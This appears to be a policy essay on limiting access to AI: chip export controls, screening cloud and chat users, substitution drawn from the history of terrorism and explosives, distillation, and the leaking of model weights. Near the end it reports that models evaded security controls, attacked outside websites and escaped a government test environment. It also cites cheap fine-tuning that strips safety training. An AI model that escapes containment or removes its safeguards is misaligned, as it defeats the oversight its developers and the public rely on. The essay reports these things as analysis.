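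Enforcement may prove the more serious weakness. The records a seller collects come from the data centre, which earns money from the customers it is vouching for, and the Bureau has few people abroad to check those records. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and agents carried out on-site checks in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by Global News. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, fairly points out that the government has not explained how it will measure success.

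The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Bureau must therefore enforce a rule that other departments wrote. WilmerHale reads the announcement's wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. The Bureau can back its enforcement with strong threats, since under the preamble, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new limits on the chips they can buy. China's foreign ministry has called the rule economic coercion and promised to respond.

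The rule does not cover a listed company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies should identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finished the proposed rule when the administration changed a year later. American courts and investigators can at least reach an American provider more easily than they can reach a data centre in Malaysia.

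### A thousand large customers

The base-rate arithmetic is much kinder to cloud providers than to airports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 customers worldwide rent large clusters and that 10 of them are fronts for a company that should not have access. The checks catch 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. Then

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50.

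About one alert in seven is true. The false-alarm rate is fifty times higher than in the airport example, but each alert is some 15,000 times more likely to be right, because one customer in a hundred is a front, whereas one traveller in 100 million is an attacker. One investigator spending a week on each of the 59 alerts could finish in little more than a year.

The weakest assumption is that the checks would catch 90 per cent of fronts. Fronts for a determined government or a rich company are built to pass an ownership check, and Epoch AI guessed that only about a quarter of chip smuggling had come to light. If the checks caught a quarter of the fronts, the list would hold two or three true alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly one alert in 21 would be true. A small office could still work through that list, but seven or eight fronts would be missing from it.

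Large cluster rentals are easier to screen than air travel, provided that someone with the power to demand ownership records does the checking. This is partly because the customer signs a contract and pays for months, leaving records of both. A cloud provider that discovers a front company in the third month can cut it off, and the customer keeps only the work it has finished and copied out. An airline has a few hours with most passengers and may never see them again, and an attacker it misses does harm during the flight. However, no single cloud provider can see what its customer rents elsewhere, so adding up those rentals would require providers to report them to a government.

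### A billion users

Most people use AI without renting chips, through a chat service or through software that sends requests to a model over an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. Chat services together have more than a billion users, so screening them, like screening airline passengers, means checking a very large number of people.

Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users intend serious harm. The highly accurate test from the airport example would flag 990 of them, along with about a million innocent people. Screening individual messages would produce even more false alarms. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A filter that wrongly stopped 0.1 per cent of them would stop 2.5 million a day, compared with fewer than 14,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical airport example.

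Wrongly refusing a prompt does much less harm than making a passenger miss a flight, so chat companies have some freedom to refuse too often. They also have something like a checkpoint, since every message passes through their servers, where a program can examine it. But they mostly don't know who their users are. Many services ask for little more than an email address, and a company that buys access through an API may have millions of users the model's developer has no direct contact with. Airports also have the advantage that someone caught with a bomb is arrested, so few attackers get a second try, whereas a refused chat user can ask again a minute later.

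Ownership checks like those in the November rule would be unworkable at this scale. Even at $5 each, identifying a billion users would cost $5 billion, and it would create a register of nearly everyone who uses AI, which many people would rightly fear. Chat companies would gain more by screening what users ask for, as metal detectors screen what passengers carry, and checking identity only for the few requests where the answer could do great harm.

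### Trusted travellers and vetted users

Airports already divide people in this way. TSA PreCheck, which began in 2011, lets travellers apply for lighter screening. They pay about $80 for five years, give fingerprints and pass a background check. In return, they keep their laptops in their bags and use a shorter queue. Staff can then spend more time on people they know nothing about. By 2024 the programme had more than 20 million members.

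A background check covers a person's past, but someone with a clean record may become dangerous later or let somebody else use their name. The TSA therefore sends PreCheck members through a detector like everyone else and picks some at random for the full search.

AI companies have begun to screen users of their strongest cyber models, which can find software flaws for defenders to fix or criminals to exploit. In February 2026 OpenAI opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals verify their identity to get help that the ordinary service may refuse. In April Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get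 the full capability.

Giving vetted cyber users a more dangerous tool than the public can have is more like letting pilots into the cockpit than like PreCheck. An airline examines pilots far more thoroughly than passengers before giving them that access, whereas PreCheck gives trusted travellers an easier way on to the same aircraft.

Vetting a few thousand security firms is as manageable as vetting a thousand cloud customers, because both numbers are small. Deciding who should be on the list is harder. A small firm or a lone researcher in a poor country may do useful defensive work but have no way to prove it. A large company with excellent references may have its password stolen. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how each account uses it and can shut the account off.

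## Substitution: what people turn to when an input is denied

People who cannot get one input often look for another. A hijacker who expects airport staff to find his gun may take hostages in an office instead, and a company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may buy Huawei's. This displacement reduces what a control achieves, so estimates of its benefit have to subtract the harm that shifts elsewhere.

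Suppose that terrorists plan 100 attacks, a new control blocks 80 of them, and half of the blocked attackers find another method. The 20 attacks that the control never touched still happen, and so do 40 displaced ones, making 60 in all. Officials who counted only blocked attacks would claim a success rate of 80 per cent, but the number of attacks has fallen by 40 per cent. If *b* is the share blocked and *d* is the share of those that move elsewhere, then

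true reduction = *b* × (1 − *d*) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The new method may also do more or less harm than the old one. If *h* is the harm of a displaced attack divided by the harm of the original, the reduction in harm is *b* × (1 − *d* × *h*). If displaced attacks do half as much harm, the reduction is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6, which is larger than the reduction in the number of attacks. If they do twice as much harm, the reduction is 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0.

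Researchers can count the attacks that happened, but they have to estimate how many would have happened without the control. Estimates of *d* are therefore rough, even for well-studied measures such as airport metal detectors.

### Metal detectors and other hostage-taking

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, by the economists Enders and Sandler (1993), uses quarterly counts of transnational attacks, those involving more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. It combines two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings. Intervention analysis adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins, here at the start of 1973, and tests whether the numbers then move to a different level.

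Research has found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. Stronger embassy defences led to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations in the long run.

In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, Enders and Sandler (2001) later explained this as a response to prices. A terrorist group has limited money and people, and divides them among types of attack to get the most from them. A control raises the price of one type, so the group carries out more of the others. They thought the embassy policy had made matters worse in one respect, because attacks on embassies usually injured nobody, whereas assassins killed staff outside the secure grounds.

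Metal detectors may have had the same drawback. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) plots hijackings against other hostage-taking, and the two move in opposite directions for three years after January 1973. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so *h* was probably above one. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after some hijackers had found ways round the detectors.

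According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a review of five studies that found a similar result. Airport security was followed by about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, and the combined change was not statistically significant. Taken literally, these figures make *d* 6.8 ÷ 6.25, or slightly more than one.

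The five studies behind that figure are weaker evidence than five independent studies would be, because four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so largely re-examined the same events. Other changes also coincided with the arrival of the detectors. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and a variable that starts in that quarter cannot easily separate the effect of the agreement from that of the detectors.

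Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors, and looked for changes in their methods, targets and weapons. They found some displacement, but also some wider reductions in attacks, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. They describe displacement as "far from inevitable".

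Whether attackers switched methods probably depended largely on what they wanted. Many American hijackers wanted passage to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. Political groups wanted publicity, ransom or the release of prisoners, which a kidnapping could also deliver. So Landes could be right that screening deterred dozens of American hijackings, and Enders and Sandler could also be right that international terrorist groups changed their methods.

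### How bombers replaced their explosives

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, repeatedly switched materials as Britain restricted them. The National Academies' *Precursor Chemicals Used to Make Homemade Explosives* (2018) describes how the group began its bombing campaign around 1971 with dynamite stolen from quarries and mines. When Britain tightened controls on dynamite, the IRA turned to a weedkiller. After the government made manufacturers dilute the weedkiller, the IRA turned to ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which many farms kept in bulk. In 1972 Britain outlawed the stronger grades. Farmers switched to a weaker fertiliser that had passed official tests, but the IRA's chemists eventually found ways to use that too.

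Substitution also changed how the IRA attacked. The fertiliser bombs were larger and heavier and had to be carried by vehicle, so the National Academies partly attribute the group's use of vehicle bombs to controls on the materials it had used before. In the 1990s the IRA used the weaker fertiliser in four major bombings, three in London and one in Manchester.

The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) concluded that controlling one chemical at a time had let the IRA adapt without reducing the damage it caused, and recommended controlling several chemicals together. But it also found that the weaker fertiliser slowed production and stopped the least capable bomb-makers, and that the IRA needed about 19 years to discover an easier way of using it. Libya's supply of Semtex to the IRA complicates this evidence, because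 British rules on farm goods could not affect it.

Bombers in Afghanistan had already switched from military explosives to fertiliser as their main material before the government banned ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser they used. According to TerraDaily's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war made from banned fertiliser*, old shells and other military explosives had fallen to 38 per cent of bomb materials in 2008 and 20 per cent in 2009, with fertiliser making up the rest. The WTO's *Afghanistan #4 (v.2)* (2020) dates the ban to a presidential decree of 21 January 2010, though some press reports put it in 2009. The ban covered import, production, sale, use and storage.

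The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010) reported that smugglers were still bringing massive amounts of ammonium nitrate into Afghanistan, almost all of it from Pakistan. That July, Afghan police seized more than 50 tons from three trucks, according to Defence IQ's *Afghan Border Police seize more than 50 tons of ammonium nitrate* (2010). Two of the trucks were in a convoy of twelve, and the other ten carried lawful fertiliser.

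Pakistani authorities had imposed their own regional ban in November 2009, but *Pakistan*, a news report on UNHCR's site, describes men smuggling the fertiliser to sell to farmers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops* notes that farming made up half of Afghanistan's economy, and farmers on both sides of the border complained that they needed the banned products. The bans therefore gave smugglers far more customers than just the bomb-makers.

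Some bombers also switched to potassium chlorate, an industrial chemical used in matches and fireworks. StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2013), a weak source from a military news site, says it cost more than fertiliser but that the bombers could afford it. It also claims that the share of NATO deaths caused by these bombs, 60 per cent in 2009, had since declined, partly because materials were harder to get. NATO troops were also getting better at finding bombs, so the decline is poor evidence that the ban worked. The National Academies add that the Taliban learned to use weaker fertiliser in a few years, while the IRA had taken decades. A control may cause less delay once somebody has shown that a substitute works.

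Jihadist attackers in Europe also moved towards home-made explosives, though a shortage of factory-made ones only partly explains the shift. The bombers who killed 193 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004 used dynamite. The London attackers in July 2005 used a home-made explosive based on hydrogen peroxide, which is sold as hair bleach. The attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 also made their own explosives, after the European Union's first limits on sales of precursor chemicals took effect in 2014.

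The National Academies committee traces the use of hydrogen peroxide from Pakistan to Jordan, Britain, Germany and eventually the United States. That suggests know-how spread from one group to another, regardless of each country's rules on dynamite. The committee's list of attacks covers only selected prominent cases, so it cannot show what share of European bombers changed materials. It does support the committee's general observation that groups look first for commercial or military explosives and make their own when they can't get them.

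### What the substitutes cost the bombers

Home-made explosives often fail. On 21 July 2005, four men tried to repeat the London bombings of two weeks earlier, but none of their bombs exploded properly and nobody died. In the Paris attacks of November 2015, three suicide bombers outside the national stadium killed one person besides themselves, while gunmen caused most of the 130 deaths.

Bombs can also kill the people who make and carry them. The Independent describes an explosion in east Belfast in the early 1970s that killed four IRA members and four local people. Such deaths had become rare by the 1990s because the IRA had learned to build in safety features. Careless handling probably caused many of the early accidents, whatever explosive was used, but a group that has to change materials repeatedly has more to learn and more chances to make a mistake.

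Buying and storing substitutes can attract attention too. In 2004 staff at a London storage company became suspicious of a customer's fertiliser and called the police, who secretly replaced it with a harmless substance. In 2011 an American chemical supplier reported a suspicious order to the FBI, which arrested a student in Texas before he could build a bomb. Neither man would have drawn attention this way if he could have obtained a finished explosive discreetly.

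These difficulties lower both *d* and *h*, since some would-be bombers give up and others build something that doesn't work. A control can therefore be useful even if it leaves several routes open, provided those routes are worse for the attacker, which is not always the case. The committee notes that terrorists have also turned to knives, guns and vehicles. In July 2016 a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice without explosives.

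### Chinese-made chips and permitted chips

Developers who cannot buy the best chips can use Chinese ones, buy weaker American ones, find methods that need less compute, or learn from someone else's model. They can also rent chips abroad, though the November rule makes this harder.

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make that year. That implies Chinese output below 500,000. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, but each of those has less computing power than an H200.

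Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about 3.9 times the electricity, so each calculation took about 2.3 times as much. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can probably supply the extra power.

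Delay is a more serious drawback. Tang and Tran say Nvidia's chips keep an advantage in software and in the networks that connect them into large clusters. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, despite help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and its next model came out late.

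Some Chinese-designed chips have been made outside China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to order more than two million pieces of silicon for its AI chips from Taiwan's TSMC. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's leading chips. Part of the apparent substitution was therefore diversion from TSMC, the manufacturer that the controls were meant to stop Huawei from using.

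Chips that American rules permit are another option. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the H20 in the quarter to April 2025, before Washington began to require licences. Tang and Tran put the H20's computing power at about a sixth of the H200's. But the H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 4,800 for the H200, and memory speed matters a great deal in inference, when a chip is running a finished model. H20s are therefore a much poorer substitute for H200s in training than in inference.

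Tang and Tran also warn that controls on one route affect demand for the others. If Chinese firms can buy plenty of H200s, they will need to rent less computing. If officials make renting harder while better chips stay off limits, those firms will have more reason to smuggle. By this reasoning, the American rule of January 2026, which made H200s easier to buy, reduces demand for rented computing, while the November rule, which made it harder to rent anything better, increases the incentive to smuggle.

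### More efficient training

DeepSeek is also the best-known example of getting more from fewer chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier rules. The final run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 it said turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, had cost a further $294,000.

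DeepSeek's V3 outperforms GPT-4 on most tests, yet Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took about six times as much computation to train. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as evidence that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers can improve their algorithms instead. It concedes that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

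A better training method takes researchers time to find but then lowers the cost of every later model, whereas a home-made explosive is dangerous and unreliable each time someone makes it. Rivals can also use the method, especially when its inventors publish it, as DeepSeek did. A developer with ten times as many chips can apply the same method and keep its tenfold advantage in chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a company with an eighth of its rival's compute could match the rival's present model after three halvings, or two years. Efficiency gains can therefore give a developer an ability that controls were meant to deny it permanently, but they do much less to close the gap with a rival that is also improving.

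DeepSeek's own statements support this view. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, the company admitted that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said that it planned to use more compute in future training.

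### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it reproduces much of the other's ability. Developers do this lawfully with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A developer can also distill a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The competitor has already paid for the compute and research that made those answers good.

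In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on the outputs of its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could produce, so only the pattern across many accounts would look suspicious.

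The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment. In 2025, DeepSeek had responded to a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models by saying that its training data came from the web and contained many answers written by those models, but that it had not collected them deliberately. Critics replied that Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's work, and had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether the three companies did what Anthropic alleged. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and outsiders cannot check the account records behind its figures.

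It is also uncertain how much the answers helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on almost 15 trillion, about 900 times as many. But developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can matter a great deal. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges look too few to explain its success, but MiniMax's 13 million could have made a real difference.

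Distillation saves money and time but sacrifices some quality. It needs a better model to learn from, so it suits a developer trying to catch up and offers little to one trying to lead. If the better model's weights are public, the developer doesn't need a fraudulent account to use it. Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because training on the better model's answers at scale still takes advanced chips. The training does, but a company can collect the answers with almost no chips of its own.

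### Delay or self-sufficiency

Supporters of the chip controls argue that every substitute leaves Chinese developers worse off than free access to Nvidia's best products would. DeepSeek's delayed model, higher electricity use and the demand for smuggled chips all fit that argument. Companies wouldn't pay well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips if Chinese ones were as good.

Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia had to buy local chips, and their money and engineering effort helped improve those chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He had an obvious interest in ending the controls, but opponents had predicted the loss of market share.

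Only the extra Chinese output caused by the controls should count against them as displacement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls deny China a million chips a year and Chinese factories make 500,000. If those factories would have made 300,000 without the controls, displacement is 200,000 out of a million, or 20 per cent. Counting all Chinese production would wrongly put it at 50 per cent.

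China would certainly have made some chips even without export controls. A 2015 industrial plan, seven years before the first controls, aimed to replace most imported chips with domestic ones. Tang and Tran report that even with H200 sales reopened, Beijing approves imports selectively and has in some cases made companies buy a minimum number of Chinese chips as well, under what reports call a 70:30 ratio. They think H200 imports may serve as a stopgap while Chinese production grows.

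How fast that production grows depends on U.S. and allied controls on the machines that make chips. ASML, for example, has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. These controls have no close counterpart in the history of explosives, since a bomb-maker denied dynamite could turn to farm goods and simple equipment, while Huawei's factories need some of the most complex machines ever built. China has so far had to make its best chips with older machines, but if it learns to make the more complex ones, the share of denied chips that it can replace will rise quickly.

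## Copying: why model weights behave unlike explosives

Thieves who steal a tonne of explosive can't copy it, and each bomb they make uses some of it up. A stolen weights file can be copied, and everyone who has a copy can use it. The theft also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it.

Nobody can recall published weights, and lawful sharing can lead to unintended publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral AI confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model that Mistral had not published. Both leaks seem to have come from someone with lawful access, not from a break-in at the developer.

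### The chance of at least one leak

Every organisation that holds a set of weights is another place from which they can escape. Suppose that ten organisations hold the same weights and that each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in any year. Each then has a 98 per cent chance of keeping them safe for a year, so

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

chance of at least one leak in five years = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

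If ten explosives stores each had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing a tonne, they would lose one tonne in total every five years, on average. A government could reasonably accept that loss while it tried to improve the locks. The first leak of a model's weights can supply everyone, and later leaks of the same file add very little.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which is probably wrong. The ten organisations may all use the same software, so a single flaw could expose them together. If they always failed together, the chance of a leak would be only 2 per cent a year. The 2 per cent is also invented, because there are too few known cases to estimate it.

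A leak is much less likely when there are fewer holders. If each holder has the same 2 per cent annual risk, the chance of a leak over five years is 18 per cent with two holders and 64 per cent with ten. Halving the risk at each of the ten lowers the figure only to 39 per cent. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret should therefore be reluctant to let partners and customers store them. A leak late in the period would do less harm, though, because better models would be available by then.

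### What a copy still needs

Someone who has the weights needs enough fast memory to hold them while the model runs. Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so

2,800 ÷ 141 = 19.9, or 20 chips.

Twenty chips fit in three ordinary servers, though the users' conversations need a little more memory. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per chip, they would cost $60 an hour. Their combined total processing performance is about 317,000, less than 3 per cent of the November rule's threshold for remote access.

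Many large models also need less calculation than their size suggests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network is active for any one task. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 per cent, are active at a time. Running such a model takes a lot of memory but relatively little calculation, and American export rules classify chips mainly by how fast they calculate.

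Small models need no special hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which a good laptop can hold, and compressed versions run on phones.

Changing a copied model can be cheap too. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Developers have since looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, but anyone with a copy of the model can keep trying indefinitely.

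| Use of copied weights | Rough hardware needed | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Run a small model privately | A laptop or phone | None |
| Remove a mid-sized model's safeguards | One or a few chips | Very little |
| Run one copy of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | About 20 data-centre chips | Little |
| Offer a large model to millions of people | Thousands of chips | Considerable |
| Train a better successor | Tens of thousands of chips | Strong |

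Chip controls would also limit a government that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once, but someone who wanted a model's help with a single attack could rent 20 chips for ten hours for about $600.

### Laws on bomb-making information

American law on spreading bomb-making instructions is a closer precedent for model weights than any of the controls on physical goods.

After the Oklahoma City bombing, some members of Congress wanted to punish people for publishing bomb-making instructions. In 1996 Congress asked the Justice Department to study the matter. The department reported a year later that anyone could already find such instructions in libraries and online. It thought the Constitution would allow a law against spreading them if prosecutors had to prove that the person spreading them had a criminal purpose or knew of one.

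In 1999, Congress made it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive, or to distribute information about doing so, with the intention that somebody will use the knowledge for a federal crime of violence (18 U.S.C. § 842(p)). It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that the person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Requiring prosecutors to prove intent or knowledge protects chemistry teachers, journalists and mining engineers, but it also makes some cases hard to win. Prosecutors charged the animal-rights activist Rodney Coronado over an answer he gave after a public talk in 2003. The jury could not agree, and he later pleaded guilty. The case against Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who gave bomb-making information to people online, was simpler, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

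If legislators treated weights as they treat bomb-making instructions, they would punish people who hand a model to a known attacker, but not people who publish one to the general public. A developer that publishes weights would almost never break such a law, because it has no particular criminal in mind and its licence terms often forbid harmful uses.

Model weights are arguably more dangerous than a manual, because a model can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes, and some models can write and run programs. Two bombings in the United States in 2025 made this a practical worry for the police.

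On 1 January 2025 a soldier shot himself in a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before explosives inside it went off, injuring seven people. Police said he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. On 17 May a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who brought it and injured four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives and that another man had sent him a precursor chemical.

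Neither case shows that the attacker needed a chatbot. Timothy McVeigh built his bomb without one, and both attackers still had to obtain materials. OpenAI could check what the Las Vegas attacker had asked because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. If he had used a copied model on his own computer, no company would have had a record of his questions or been able to refuse them.

### The fight over encryption code

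Encryption software is more like model weights than instructions are, because it does something when a computer runs it. Until late 1996 the US State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign messages.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors had no way to recover those copies. They investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

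The rules also drew an odd distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing printed encryption code, but not a floppy disk of the same code. Zimmermann's supporters later printed the PGP source code (the version that programmers write and read) as a set of books and sent them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

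The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants lacked procedural protections, such as a firm deadline for a decision and a right to go to court.

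The appeals court then cancelled the panel's decision by agreeing to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. In January 2000, before that hearing, the government relaxed the rules so that anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet as long as they notified officials. A few months later another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

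Commercial pressure probably contributed more than the lawsuits to the government's retreat. American companies could export only weakened encryption, and they were losing customers to foreign companies that sold strong encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the weakened encryption, so a control meant for foreigners had left Americans less secure as well.

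The argument that persuaded the judges about source code is weaker for weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea from them. The file is also far too large to smuggle out as a book, since 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 billion pages at 500 numbers a page. Governments could regulate the few large websites where most people download open models, though a popular model would also spread through file-sharing networks that nobody runs.

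### Protecting weights from theft

A developer that doesn't publish its weights has to stop other people from taking them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer and defined five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop:

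- level 1: amateurs
- level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- level 3: criminal gangs and disloyal employees
- level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- level 5: those states' highest-priority operations

RAND thought that level 5 was out of reach at the time, and that getting there would take years and require help from governments.

Anthropic adopted a stronger security standard in May 2025, when it released a model that it thought might help people make biological weapons. The standard has more than 100 measures and is meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic does not claim that it would stop the most sophisticated state operations, or employees working for such a state. The standard roughly matches RAND's level 3. The other leading developers are hard to rank because companies mostly describe their own security and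 outsiders seldom test it in public.

Because model weights are such large files, Anthropic's measures include a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 22,400 gigabits, which would take about six hours to send at one gigabit a second. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take 26 days, giving staff much longer to notice. The limit is less effective against a dishonest employee with access to the machines themselves.

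In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They also report that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. These were failures to contain a model, not thefts of weights. But a model that can get past the limits of a test may also find weaknesses that a thief could use, and security plans written around human attackers may not allow for that.

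### The American licence requirement

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence requirement for exporting model weights, with its own classification code, ECCN 4E091. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls it the first export control of this kind.

ChinaTalk gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The control covered only closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published. The Bureau wanted developers to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions.

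The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that exporting a model always raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a trusted company in an allied country. The leak calculation supports this, since each new holder adds to the risk. The Bureau said it controlled the weights and not the design because developers often publish a model's basic design, or rivals can work it out, which may be much easier than training new weights. It also accepted that American companies might need to keep models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, so it chose licences instead of a ban.

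A licence requirement does not directly prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. It could have helped by making good security a condition of lawful exports, at modest cost because only a few companies had models above the threshold. Awkwardly, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one guarded data centre in a friendly country, but not to publish them for the whole world. The Bureau defended the exemption for published weights by arguing that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time.

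No developer had to comply, because the new administration suspended the Diffusion Rule two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline, claiming that it would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations. ChinaTalk dates the end of the weights control to the suspension, but the control remained in the regulations until November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule states that the earlier one "has never been enforced".

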